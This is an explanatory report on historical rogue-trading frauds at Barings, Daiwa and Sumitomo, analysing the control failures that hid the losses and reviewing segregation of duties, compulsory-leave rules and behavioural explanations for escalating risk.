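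In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors described Leeson's control of both the trading and back offices as "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he stop supervising the back-office team, signing cheques, and approving the SIMEX and bank reconciliations. Jones replied that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect", but Leeson kept them all. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office, but managers objected that there was too little work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. In later litigation Jones said that the chief executive had ordered him to concentrate on problems at another office, according to The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*.

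Late in 1994 Walz and her superior, Ron Baker, complained that they could not get detailed enough answers about Singapore's records. A report by a senior colleague satisfied them about the cost of the funding, but Hawes pointed out that someone still had to reconcile the client loans. Barings gave this task to Jones and Leeson. It also asked another executive to go to Singapore and supervise the back office, but he declined.

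SIMEX asked BFS on 5 January 1995 about a shortfall in the margin for account 88888 and followed up on 11 January with one of the two letters it sent the company. In it, SIMEX put the shortfall at about $116 million and the account's initial margin at more than $342 million. SIMEX believed the account belonged to a customer and suspected Barings of financing that customer's margin, which SIMEX rule 822 prohibited. SIMEX also objected that nobody at BFS could explain the problem while Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and BFS did not send a copy of SIMEX's letter to the heads of operations in London.

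That same month Coopers & Lybrand found the ¥7.8 billion gap in BFS's accounts. For two weeks the auditors could not get a satisfactory explanation from Leeson, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*. They told senior managers, who heard two accounts. In one, Leeson had arranged an unauthorised option deal between Spear, Leeds & Kellogg and another bank. In the other, BFS had paid a huge sum to the wrong firm. Either account should have led to an investigation, but managers described the gap as an "operational error" at meetings on 6, 8 and 13 February. Baker later told MPs that someone had fraudulently used his name on 2 February to get the auditors to approve the transaction, The Independent reported.

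There were questions from outside too. Osaka's exchange published members' positions every week, so other traders could see how much Barings had bought. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, asked Barings about its positions. Members of the committee that monitored market risk worried about their size, but thought that equal sales in Singapore covered them. (The British and Singapore inquiries later disagreed about senior managers' part in the affair.)

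Hawes went to Singapore on 6 February, and by then Bax accepted that someone else should run settlements. BFS officials discovered what 88888 was on 24 February, after Leeson had disappeared, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*. Barings went into administration two days later, and the Dutch group ING bought it for £1. In December a Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison after he admitted deceiving the auditors and cheating SIMEX (Vines, 1995, *Singapore court sentences Leeson to six years' jail*).

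### Segregation of duties in a small office

Taking the four duties away from Leeson would have been a start, but whoever took them over also needed independent records and a manager outside the trading desk. An office the size of BFS could have divided the work as follows:

1. The trader deals on the exchange and reports each trade, but cannot enter or change anything in the settlement system.
2. A settlement manager, whose pay and promotion depend on the head of operations in London, receives the exchange's records directly and books each trade at the price they show. Any correction needs a second person's approval.
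3. London alone can open an account or remove one from a report. It regularly compares its list of accounts with the exchange's.
4. The settlement manager compares positions and cash with the exchange's statement every day, account by account, and reports unexplained differences to London. Error accounts have a low limit, and the manager closes any open position in them within a day.
5. The settlement manager sends the exchange its position reports. The trader has no part in preparing them.
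6. Payments need two signatures, neither of them the trader's. London recalculates the margin from the positions and pays only what it can match to a client or to the bank's own trades.
7. Auditors obtain confirmations directly from the exchange, the bank and the other party to each trade.

The main expense of separating settlement from trading would have been at least one experienced employee, plus a substitute for holidays. Managers may have been right that BFS alone could not keep that person busy, but Barings also had a securities company in Singapore, and the two could have shared a settlement manager. Moving the work to London would have been slower. Singapore's trading day begins around midnight in London, and SIMEX could call for margin during the day, so BFS would have needed either a local person with authority to pay or a reserve of cash already in place. Requiring a second approval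 would also have slowed corrections. The expense looks small beside the $720,000 bonus Barings proposed to pay Leeson for 1994.

The table sets out how far this division of work would have stopped each form of concealment.

| What Leeson did | Effect of an independent back office | Other check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed 88888 from London's reports | Prevents it, if London controls the reports | Compare the accounts with SIMEX's list |
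| Changed prices after cross-trades | Prevents it, if staff book SIMEX's prices | Review of large trades between the bank's own accounts |
| Cleared the balance at month end | Prevents most false entries, if staff demand evidence | Review of entries reversed the next day |
| Netted accounts to cut margin | Prevents it, if the trader cannot alter the report | None, if SIMEX's rules are clear to staff |
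| Sold options for cash | Does not prevent the sale, but reveals it by the next day | Compare trades with the trader's mandate |
| Gave auditors forged documents | Does not prevent forgery | Direct confirmation by the auditors |
| Asked London for unexplained cash | Takes the requests out of his hands | Match every payment to positions |

The High Court found that Leeson's double role had increased the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. But the judge was deciding what an auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, when BFS was still small. In a separate case against three Barings directors, another judge listed Leeson's full control of both offices among their failures, according to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*. The second judge's view fits the evidence better, because changing prices, clearing the month-end balance and netting the margin all depended on staff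 who took orders from Leeson.

The treasury and settlement staff in London did not work for Leeson, however, and the London office received margin details for all of BFS's trades each day, according to WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades*, a trade-press account of the Singapore inquiry. Several of those staff doubted his figures, but the London office kept sending the money.

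## Daiwa and Sumitomo, 1995–1996: losses hidden for a decade

Barings collapsed less than three years after Nick Leeson opened account 88888, because it had to find cash for his losses. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of the Japanese bank Daiwa, lost about $1.1 billion over 11 years. He covered the losses by selling securities that the branch held for its customers and for itself. Yasuo Hamanaka, the chief copper trader at Sumitomo Corporation, hid losses for about a decade, and the company eventually put them at $2.6 billion. Sumitomo, a trading company rather than a bank, supplied copper to manufacturers, mainly in Asia, and used futures to protect itself against price changes.

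### How Iguchi paid for his losses

Iguchi joined the branch in 1976 as an administrative clerk, began trading in 1984 and became head of its US Treasury bond operations in 1986, according to *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*, a trade-press chronology. He also ran the New York branch's custody department, which looked after securities for customers. The branch kept its customers' Treasury securities, and its own, in an account at Bankers Trust, another New York bank. The Federal Reserve (1995), relying largely on Iguchi's written confession, alleged that he could also influence the back office that processed his trades.

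His first hidden loss, in 1984, was only $200,000. Usborne (1995), in *Dark secret of Mr 52*, described how Iguchi covered this loss and the later ones:

1. He traded Treasury securities secretly and left the trades out of the branch's books, which showed invented profits instead.
2. When he lost money, he sold securities from Daiwa's account at Bankers Trust and used the proceeds to cover the loss. The sales slips came to him.
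3. Bankers Trust sent a correct statement of the account every month. It reached Iguchi first, and he disposed of it.
4. He forged a new statement on Bankers Trust stationery, which showed the missing securities as still in the account.
5. He always found enough money to meet customers' claims, so none of them had a reason to complain.

Suppose the account should hold $100 million of bonds and the trader has secretly sold $10 million of them. The true statement shows $90 million, but the forged statement and the branch's own ledger both show $100 million, so reconciling the two finds no discrepancy. The trader still has to pay the owners interest on the missing bonds, and can raise the money by selling more. At an interest rate of 7%, the gap would nearly double in ten years even without further trading losses. Iguchi's lawyer said that his client had really lost about $650 million, and these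 interest payments might explain part of the difference between that figure and the reported loss.

Iguchi made about 30,000 unauthorised trades, or about 11 every working day. American prosecutors listed 11 forged Bankers Trust statements in their charges against Daiwa, for dates between November 1986 and June 1995. Yamada, in *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)*, translates the list and a summary of a later Osaka judgment against some of the bank's directors. The missing securities included $377 million that belonged to customers.

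### The confession and the two months after it

Daiwa's president, Akira Fujita, received a letter from Iguchi on 24 July 1995 confessing to the trading, the sales and the forgeries. Fujita sent an executive to New York, who confirmed the loss by 30 July. When Daiwa asked Bankers Trust directly about the account, it learned that the securities there were worth $3.5 billion, compared with the $4.6 billion shown on Iguchi's latest statement.

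US rules required Daiwa to report a suspected crime within 30 days. It took 56 days, and its managers continued the deception during that time. Around 1 August the branch issued false custody statements, and two weeks later it forged the Bankers Trust statement for July. The Osaka court found that the branch manager, Masahiro Tsuda, had forged these records himself. At the end of August the bank created false orders to transfer $600 million in Treasury securities, and in September it gave a false reason for the transfer. It also sold $500 million of its own preferred shares before it disclosed the loss.

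Fujita told Japan's Ministry of Finance about the loss on 8 August. By Yamada's account, an official there answered that it was not a good time to make the matter public, and Daiwa's directors took this as permission not to tell the Americans. The court did not find enough evidence that the ministry had ordered them to stay silent. The bank first contacted American lawyers on 25 August and reported the loss to the US authorities on 18 September. The FBI arrested Iguchi a few days later.

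Daiwa expected to write off the loss and still make a profit of about $70 million for the half-year, but it lost its American business because of the deception. The FDIC's *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (1995) records that federal and state regulators announced on 2 November that Daiwa had to close its US banking operations within 90 days. The FDIC insures American bank deposits and supervised a Daiwa subsidiary in New York. After the investigations began, Daiwa also admitted that this subsidiary had lost about $97 million between 1984 and 1987, and that it had hidden the loss by passing it to affiliates abroad. Senior managers had taken part in hiding it.

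The Justice Department charged Daiwa with 24 offences. The bank pleaded guilty to 16 and paid a $340 million fine. Japan's finance ministry banned it from opening new offices abroad and made it reduce its overseas lending and securities business, according to The Independent's *Tokyo joins US in punishing Daiwa*.

### Why supervisors' visits did not expose Iguchi

The New York branch was inspected often. Its staff inspected it every month, internal auditors made their own checks, and outside accountants audited it every three years. Daiwa told reporters that the Bank of Japan had also audited it twice. American examiners came every year after Congress tightened the rules on foreign banks in 1991.

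The Osaka court found the same mistake in all of the bank's own inspections and in the outside accountants' audit. The inspectors obtained the Bankers Trust statement through Daiwa's custody department and compared it with the branch's ledger. Iguchi had written one of these records and could falsify the other, so the inspectors were not checking the bank's record against an outsider's, as they thought.

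American examiners noticed that Iguchi had two jobs. The Federal Reserve and the New York State Banking Department criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again a year later. According to the criminal charges, the bank moved its securities traders from its downtown office to midtown during the 1992 examination, which hid how closely trading and custody were connected. In 1993 the Federal Reserve discovered that the branch had deceived it about some matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa ‘Clues’* reports that Federal Reserve staff prepared an enforcement action but dropped it when Daiwa promised to deal with their concerns.

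Daiwa then assured the Federal Reserve in writing that it had separated the two functions. Usborne reported that Iguchi gave up trading in October 1993 and kept the settlement work. According to the criminal charges, he continued to supervise the officer in charge of Treasury trading until September 1995.

Even if Daiwa had kept its promise, the existing loss might have stayed hidden. Under the plan, Iguchi would have stopped trading but stayed in the custody department, where he could keep intercepting statements. Moving him out of that department would have been more likely to expose him, because someone else would have received the next statement from Bankers Trust.

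Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told the Senate in November 1995 that examiners had missed some clues. They had told Daiwa that Iguchi should not be responsible for both trading and the accounts, but had not focused on the possibility that he was using both roles to hide the misuse of customers' money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995). They treated the dual role as a weakness for managers to correct in future. They could also have checked whether anyone had already abused it by confirming the account with Bankers Trust, which was in the same city.

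The Federal Reserve and the Osaka court disagreed about the main cause. The Federal Reserve blamed Daiwa for failing to separate trading from custody and the back office. The court found that the branch had had rules on separating them since 1984, and it could not conclude that a defect in those rules explained the fraud. The court instead blamed the failure to contact Bankers Trust directly. It is right that a direct request would have exposed the forgeries even while Iguchi handled both trading and custody. But he could sell customers' securities only because he controlled them, and the branch's written rules had not prevented that.

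### Hamanaka's notebooks and the brokers' credit

Hamanaka joined Sumitomo in 1970, moved to its copper section in 1973 and became its head in August 1987. The section traded both physical copper and futures. A company that has bought copper for later resale can hedge by selling futures, because it gains on them if the copper price falls. Large futures trades were therefore part of Hamanaka's job, which helped make speculative ones look normal.

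Around the time of Hamanaka's promotion, the section was losing money on physical copper. He and a colleague tried to win it back by speculating in futures and lost more. *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, a May 1998 settlement order by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, refers to him only as "Sumitomo's copper trader". According to the order, he kept the unauthorised trades out of the company's books and recorded them in personal notebooks.

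Hamanaka's trades were real, and the other parties expected Sumitomo to pay. As long as the company's accountants did not know about a purchase, their books showed no position from it, so he did not need to invent a sale to cancel it.

From late 1993 Hamanaka worked with a newly formed copper merchant in New York. He opened what the two called "B" accounts at several brokers and let the merchant's staff trade through them in Sumitomo's name and on its credit. The brokers wanted proof that the company had agreed to this, so he gave them powers of attorney with forged signatures of his superiors. According to Sumitomo, its senior managers did not know what he was doing.

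### The attempt to hold up the copper price

Hamanaka also signed contracts to buy 1,194,000 tonnes of copper from the merchant between 1994 and 1997. They had an unusual price formula. Sumitomo paid the market price or an agreed minimum, whichever was higher, and the merchant gave back 30% of any amount by which the market exceeded the minimum. In simple form, Sumitomo's net cost per tonne was:

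Net cost = max(P, M) − 0.3 × max(P − M, 0)

Here P is the market price at shipment and M is the minimum. With a minimum of $2,000 a tonne, Sumitomo would pay a net $2,560 for copper worth $2,800, but $2,000 for copper worth $1,800. On 30,000 tonnes a month, it would save $7.2 million in the first case and lose $6 million in the second. Sumitomo and the merchant therefore both stood to gain from a higher price.

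The contracts also let Hamanaka claim that he was buying so much metal because Sumitomo needed it for customers. But Sumitomo immediately resold half of the copper due in 1995 and 1996 to the merchant's own supplier, and never took delivery of it.

In 1995 Hamanaka and the merchant tried to control the copper available on the London Metal Exchange (LME). Someone who has sold copper futures there must either buy them back or deliver metal from an approved warehouse. If one group owns all the metal in the warehouses and has also bought most of the futures, the sellers have to accept its terms. The price for immediate delivery then rises above the price for later delivery, a pattern called backwardation.

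By 24 November 1995 Sumitomo owned 93% of the copper stocks in LME warehouses through a single broker. Together with the merchant, it held up to 100% at times that quarter. The price of copper for immediate delivery rose to more than $300 above the price for later delivery, and Sumitomo profited by selling some of its positions and lending others.

These profits were small compared with the $2.6 billion in losses. The CFTC set its $125 million penalty at roughly what Sumitomo had gained from the manipulation, which was less than 5% of the losses. The high price also inflated the apparent value of the copper Hamanaka still held, but he could not sell so much without pushing the price down. After Sumitomo announced his dismissal, copper fell from about $2,800 a tonne to below $2,000, a loss of about $80 million for every 100,000 tonnes held.

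### How Sumitomo's losses came out

Some people in the copper market had been suspicious for years. In a 1991 letter to the LME, an American trader alleged that Hamanaka had asked him to confirm a series of fake trades, according to The Northern Miner's *Collapse of copper price wreaks havoc on LME*. As late as 12 June 1996, the LME's chairman, Raj Bagri, told reporters that he did not believe anyone had manipulated the market. The next day Sumitomo told the CFTC that it had discovered large unreported losses. The CFTC (1996) had by then been investigating the company's copper trading for more than seven months.

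A Japanese court sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison. Sumitomo settled with the CFTC for $150 million without admitting or denying the agency's findings. Of that, $125 million was a penalty and $25 million was set aside for people who had suffered losses. Sumitomo also paid $8 million to British regulators, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

Sumitomo maintained that Hamanaka had acted without his superiors' knowledge. The CFTC made no finding on this, because the company was legally responsible for his actions either way. But it found that company officials had overlooked signs of his misconduct and failed to act on warnings from the market.

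### Why both men lasted so long

The table compares the two cases. The last row gives the outside confirmation most likely to have exposed each man.

| | Iguchi at Daiwa | Hamanaka at Sumitomo |
|---|---|---|
| Years with the employer | 19 | 26 |
| Time in the job | 11 years trading Treasury securities | 23 years in the copper section, almost nine as its head |
| False record | Securities listed that he had already sold | Real trades missing from the books |
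| Forged documents | Statements from Bankers Trust | Superiors' signatures on powers of attorney |
| Who had the true record | Bankers Trust | Sumitomo's brokers |
| Confirmation needed | List of securities held, sent straight to auditors | List of every account and open trade in Sumitomo's name, sent straight to the finance department |

Daiwa's position would have been easy to confirm, because the branch claimed to own securities held at a known bank. Sumitomo's was harder, because its books left out things the company owed. An accountant who asks brokers to confirm only the trades in the books will miss the others, so the request has to cover every account in the company's name and go to every broker the company might have used, including those missing from the books.

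Confirmation must also come from somebody with no stake in the fraud. The New York merchant would have been a poor source of confirmation for Sumitomo because it was Hamanaka's partner. The brokers could have checked with Hamanaka's superiors before accepting the powers of attorney, using an address he had not given them.

Both men also benefited from their employers' trust. The Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted Fujita as saying of Iguchi, "We entrusted him with everything." The Japanese court that sentenced Hamanaka found that Sumitomo had looked only at the profits he showed and had "trusted [him] too much". Heinz Binggeli, an American risk consultant, told Usborne that Japanese firms still trusted individuals without asking questions, which no longer happened in the United States. The trust that the American firm Kidder Peabody placed in Joseph Jett is a strong argument against that explanation.

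Both men needed to stay in their posts to keep the losses hidden. Iguchi's forgeries had to agree with the previous month's, and Hamanaka recorded his positions only in his notebooks. Daiwa moved staff sent from Japan between jobs, but it did not rotate Iguchi, whom it had hired locally. He also rarely took more than two or three days' holiday at a time.

Sumitomo moved Hamanaka out of the copper section on 8 May 1996 and reported the hidden losses five weeks later. The timing does not prove that the move exposed him, because the CFTC's investigation may have contributed to both events. There were also good reasons to leave a specialist like him in place, since his job depended on knowing the market and a replacement would have needed time to learn it.

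## Compulsory leave for traders, from 1996

Toshihide Iguchi, who hid Daiwa's losses, rarely took more than a few days off at a time. In December 1996, 15 months after Daiwa reported those losses to the US authorities, the Federal Reserve reminded banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from work for longer. *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) sets a minimum of two consecutive weeks. Stephen Schemering, who signed the covering letter, explained that most frauds need "the continual presence of the wrongdoer". He referred to recent trading losses from illegal activities but did not name a bank.

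### Why absence exposes a fraud

Someone hiding a position has to keep renewing the false entries, answer questions about them and intercept any outside statement that contradicts them. A substitute who doesn't know about the fraud will do none of this. The table shows how this applies to the methods of concealment described so far.

| Concealment | What the trader had to keep doing | What a substitute would probably see |
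|---|---|---|
| False profits at Kidder | Enter new exchanges as the gains on old ones ran off | Daily losses that no market move explains |
| Account 88888 at Barings | Clear the balance at month end and ask London for cash | A large deficit, and margin calls on unknown positions |
| Missing securities at Daiwa | Replace the monthly statement from Bankers Trust | The true statement |
| Unbooked trades at Sumitomo | Deal with brokers about trades recorded only in notebooks | Queries about trades missing from the books |
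| False sale with a deferred start | Cancel it before confirmation is due and enter another | A counterparty that knows nothing of the trade |

The effect would have been quick at Kidder. The $800 million exchange in the earlier example loses about $110,000 of its false profit a day. If the trader takes leave for 14 days and nobody enters a new exchange, the desk reports about $1.5 million of unexplained losses.

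Iguchi's fraud needed attention less often, because Bankers Trust sent its statement only once a month. If a trader must act every T days and goes away for L days, starting on a random date, the chance that action falls due during the absence is:

P = L / T (or 1, if L is longer than T)

If a statement arrives once a month, the chance that it arrives while a trader is away is 14/30, or 47%, for two weeks' leave and 10% for a three-day holiday. With one two-week absence a year, the chance that at least one statement arrives during leave reaches about 85% after three years. But a trader who picks the dates can leave just after one statement arrives and return before the next. The Federal Reserve asks for an absence long enough for all pending transactions to clear, which could take months for a trade with a deferred start. A substitute should therefore check open trades with the other parties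 rather than wait for them to fall due.

A substitute can sometimes uncover fraud just by looking at the records. *A midnight arrest and the anatomy of a bank fraud* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) describes an officer at a Mumbai branch of a state-owned Indian bank who allegedly stole ₹16 crore (160 million rupees) over three years by transferring money out of dormant accounts and cashing in elderly customers' fixed deposits. The bank required one employee to enter each transaction and another to approve it, but the branch manager had given the officer her password so that the end-of-day reports would be on time.

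He took no leave until his father fell seriously ill and he rushed home. The colleague who covered his desk then found unusual withdrawals from dormant accounts, which internal and external auditors had missed for three years. The officer confessed in custody that he had lost all the money on betting apps. Bandyopadhyay does not name him or the bank, which makes the account hard to check.

### The two-week rule

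The Federal Reserve expects each bank to identify its sensitive positions first. The bank should focus on employees who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or gain access to its books, and on anyone who can influence them. The Federal Reserve particularly emphasizes trading and wire transfers, including staff there who also reconcile records or do other back-office work, as both Iguchi and Nick Leeson did. A bank can meet the two-week minimum through holidays, job rotation or both. Small banks may instead rotate duties continuously.

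The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of its manual for bank examiners, recommends the same two weeks for all officers and employees. A bank without such a policy should set up other controls and enforce them strictly. Examiners take any significant weakness into account when they rate the bank's management.

No US law or Federal Reserve regulation requires the leave, according to *Why Two Weeks?*, a reply to a reader on the trade website BankersOnline, which had asked the Federal Reserve. The FDIC's binding standards are more general and require controls that suit a bank's size and the risks of its business. A bank that ignores the two-week recommendation therefore risks criticism and a lower rating rather than a penalty for breaking a specific leave law. The recommendation is still current, as the Federal Reserve revised its guidance in October 2025 only to remove references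 to reputational risk.

The Basel Committee's recommendation of two weeks' leave extends beyond the United States because the committee includes British, European and Asian supervisors. They decide how to apply its guidelines to the banks they oversee.

The accounting firm PwC (2008) reviewed Société Générale's controls after the Kerviel fraud and found that the bank required only five consecutive days of leave in Asia. PwC recommended ten working days for high-risk staff there, in line with the other offices it reviewed.

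### How traders can get round compulsory leave

A trader can take the required number of days off and still keep a fraud going, because days off help to expose fraud only if they are consecutive. Someone who takes 15 separate Fridays off uses three working weeks of leave without giving anyone else time to run the book. The dates matter too, as the example of the monthly statement shows. The FDIC advises auditors and senior officers to plan job rotations without warning the employees concerned. A bank could do the same with leave, although this would make family holidays harder to plan.

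Remote access can defeat the purpose of the leave, because a trader who can still log in could cancel a false sale and enter a new one within minutes. The Federal Reserve advises that banks must block remote access for the policy to be effective. The FDIC asks managers only to consider suspending or restricting access, or at least monitoring it. Blocking the trader's own account is not enough if the trader knows someone else's password, as the officer in Mumbai did.

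The FDIC warns that leave loses most or all of its benefit unless another employee does the absent trader's daily work. A colleague may keep the positions untouched for two weeks, or follow instructions that the trader left behind or sends by phone. The Federal Reserve tells banks not to let colleagues carry out such instructions. At Kidder, Joseph Jett's staff helped him cancel exchanges before they settled, so his scheme might have survived a holiday. At Société Générale, an assistant entered almost 15% of Kerviel's false trades. The bank's inspectors suspected collusion but left that question to the courts. A substitute from another desk would be safer, and should start by comparing every open position with an outside record.

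The substitute should also receive the trader's post, calls and statements. The Federal Reserve's guidance omits this step, but the Barings case shows why it matters. Leeson's absence in January 1995 helped to expose the margin shortfall in account 88888, but a manager then let him draft the reply to the exchange.

Managers sometimes have good reasons to excuse a trader from leave, such as when nobody else understands the position. The Federal Reserve accepts exceptions if managers document them and tell internal audit who is exempt and why. The FDIC wants a bank's board to review the policy and any exceptions every year. Without such a review, a manager whose bonus depends on the trader's profits may be the only person who knows about the exemption.

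Job rotation avoids some of these difficulties, since the employee does not come back after two weeks. However, an employee who moves from control work to a trading desk brings detailed knowledge of the bank's checks, as Leeson did. After the Kerviel fraud, Société Générale's inspectors treated such moves as a warning sign when they looked for similar cases.

### The holidays Jérôme Kerviel did not take

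Kerviel's managers knew that he avoided taking holidays. The head of Delta One, two levels above him, formally raised it four times, in February and November 2007 and in Kerviel's annual appraisals for 2006 and 2007. Kerviel repeatedly cited his father's death, and the manager accepted his explanations. In February 2007 the desk had no direct manager to pursue the matter, because the last one had resigned and the bank had not yet replaced him.

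Most managers would find it hard to argue with a bereaved employee about taking leave. A rule that covers everyone makes this easier, because the manager can insist without implying that the employee has done anything wrong. Société Générale apparently had such a rule. A BusinessWeek article reposted on the blog hersantowibowo (2008) describes an existing requirement for traders to take at least 15 days' holiday a year, and an exception for Kerviel. He told investigators that he had taken only four days off in 2007.

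Two weeks away at the end of June 2007 would have been dangerous for him, because his hidden position in index futures stood at EUR 28 billion and somebody else would have had to cancel and replace the false trades that concealed it. Early December would have been safer, because he had closed his positions in November, but he still had a profit of roughly EUR 1.5 billion to hide. The assistant's role adds to the doubt about whether leave alone would have exposed him.

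The inspectors considered the missed holidays a less important warning than signs such as his rapidly growing profits and unusual cash flows. After the fraud, the bank tightened its monitoring of consecutive leave, and PwC found the new procedure in place by the end of April 2008.

### Evidence that leave reduces fraud

The FDIC calls leave policies "highly effective in preventing embezzlements" but gives no supporting figures. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, does publish figures. *Occupational Fraud 2026* draws on 2,402 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners, which ACFE members investigated in 143 countries and territories. For each of 18 controls, it compares the median loss at organisations that had the control with the median at those that did not. It counts job rotation and compulsory leave as a single control. The table gives a selection.

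| Control | Share of cases where it was in place | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% lower |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% lower |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% lower |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% lower |
| External audit of the accounts | 83% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% lower |
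| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% lower |

Frauds also ended sooner in organisations with leave or rotation rules, after a median of eight months instead of 12. Supervisors would expect this if absence exposes fraud, but these comparisons do not prove that the rules caused the difference.

A written code of conduct seems unlikely to halve losses by itself. Organisations that write one probably also supervise their staff better in other ways, and the same may be true of those that insist on leave. Leave or rotation rules exist at 32% of organisations with at least 100 employees and 8% of smaller ones. But size alone cannot explain the gap in losses, because the median loss was $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 at those with 10,000 or more.

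The survey also includes only discovered frauds, which can distort the comparison. Suppose an organisation without compulsory leave discovers three frauds, of $100,000, $128,000 and $300,000. It then introduces compulsory leave, and substitutes discover two more, of $20,000 and $65,000, that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The median falls from $128,000 to $100,000, although the first three frauds cost as much as before. The survey can also understate the benefit of compulsory leave, because it omits the frauds that leave deters.

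Most of these cases also differ greatly from rogue trading. The median fraud at a bank or other financial firm in the survey cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of Leeson's losses. A rule that exposes a clerk's thefts may work less well against a trader who has assistants, remote access and false trades with start dates months away.

Refusing to take holidays is an uncertain warning sign for similar reasons. ACFE reports a median loss of $250,000 in cases where the fraudster had refused holidays, but investigators noted the refusal after they knew about the fraud. Société Générale's inspectors used low absence as one of several signs when they searched for other traders using Kerviel's methods. They examined 315 employees and found none. They did not report how many of the 315 had avoided holidays, but the result suggests that these signs also pick out many innocent people.

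A bank could test the rule more directly by sending similar desks on leave in random order and recording what the substitutes find. Comparing those desks with desks still waiting for leave would largely remove the effect of better management elsewhere in the bank. But large trading frauds are so rare that one bank would mostly learn about smaller errors and breaches.

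## Why hidden losses grow: explanations offered after 1995

Nick Leeson at Barings and Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa could have confessed while their hidden losses were small enough for their employers to absorb. Three ideas may explain why a trader in that position takes bigger risks instead. Two from psychology, prospect theory and escalation of commitment, treat the extra risk as a mistake, while gambling for resurrection, from economics, treats it as a sensible choice for someone who already faces ruin.

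### Prospect theory

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, often where they started, and take more risk when they face a loss. In one experiment with hypothetical money, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the gains into losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble's average loss was larger (0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200).

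The theory explains this by assuming that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss equals its square root. A trader who has lost 100 and stops feels a pain of 10. If he bets another 100 at even odds, he ends with a loss of either zero or 200, and his average pain is 0.5 × √200, or about 7.1. The bet feels better than stopping, although the expected loss is still 100. He prefers the bet only while he measures from where he stood before the loss. Once he accepts the loss as his new starting point, the same bet offers an equal chance of gaining or losing 100, which most people turn down.

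### Escalation of commitment

People may also put more into a failing project because they chose it themselves. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this on 240 business students, who acted out an investment decision at a company with falling income:

1. Some students chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, would receive an extra $10 million. The others learned that someone else had already chosen.
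2. The students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either better or worse than the other.
3. Each student decided how to invest a further $20 million.

In an experiment, students gave a failing business line far more money if they had chosen it themselves. A common explanation is that they wanted to justify their first decision. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, added that a larger commitment can often win back a loss, so a single setback may start a cycle of growing commitments.

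Other researchers have had mixed success repeating the experiment. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), used Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers and found that responsibility made no difference. Participants put more money into the line that was doing better. But the researchers did not ask the responsible participants to justify their first choice, as Staw had, which could matter if self-justification causes the effect.

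Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a similar test using standard methods from experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Responsibility for a bad decision may well lead people to spend more on it, but the effect is too unreliable to predict what any one trader will do.

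### Gambling for resurrection

Economists say the owners of a nearly bankrupt firm are "gambling for resurrection" when they use their creditors' money for bets that are unlikely to pay off. A trader with a hidden loss is in a similar position. Suppose he has hidden a loss of £50 million, and the bank will dismiss him if it discovers a loss of any size. If he recovers the full £50 million before the bank finds out, he keeps a job worth £1 million to him.

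| Trader's choice | Bank's final loss | Bank's expected loss | Expected value to the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | £50 million | £50 million | 0 |
| Bet £50 million at even odds | 0 or £100 million | £50 million | £500,000 |
| Bet £50 million with a 1 in 10 chance of winning | 0 or £100 million | £90 million | £100,000 |

The trader gains from either bet, even the one that costs the bank an extra £40 million on average. Losses of £50 million and £100 million are equally bad for him, so he ignores the difference. In reality, a bigger loss may bring a longer prison sentence, but a trader who already expects to lose his career and freedom may not care much about that.

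### The doubling strategy

A trader can make recovery very likely by doubling the stake after each loss. Suppose he starts with a fair bet of 1 and stops after his first win or after ten straight losses.

| Bet | Stake | Total lost if every bet so far has lost | Chance of having won by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 | 99.9% |

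Any win recovers all the earlier losses plus 1. If he wins the third bet, for example, he gains 4 after losing 3. Ten straight losses cost 1,023 and occur once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. His expected gain is therefore:

(1,023/1,024) × 1 − (1/1,024) × 1,023 = 0

Doubling does not improve the odds. It exchanges frequent small losses for a rare and very large one.

Until that loss arrives, the trader looks highly skilled. He has a 91% chance of completing 100 attempts without a disaster, and the chance falls to 50% only after about 710. Each attempt before the loss gains 1, so a risk manager who judges him by how much his results vary will see no risk. Brown and Steenbeek (2001), in *Doubling*, a study of Leeson's trading, warned that a bank may come to depend on such a trader before he fails. They also thought doubling had important consequences for value-at-risk controls.

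### Whether Leeson was doubling

Leeson himself described his trading this way. Brown and Steenbeek quote his memoir, in which he says he was increasingly sure that his "doubling up and doubling up would pay off". The doubling did pay off in 1993, and until October of that year he always recovered his losses.

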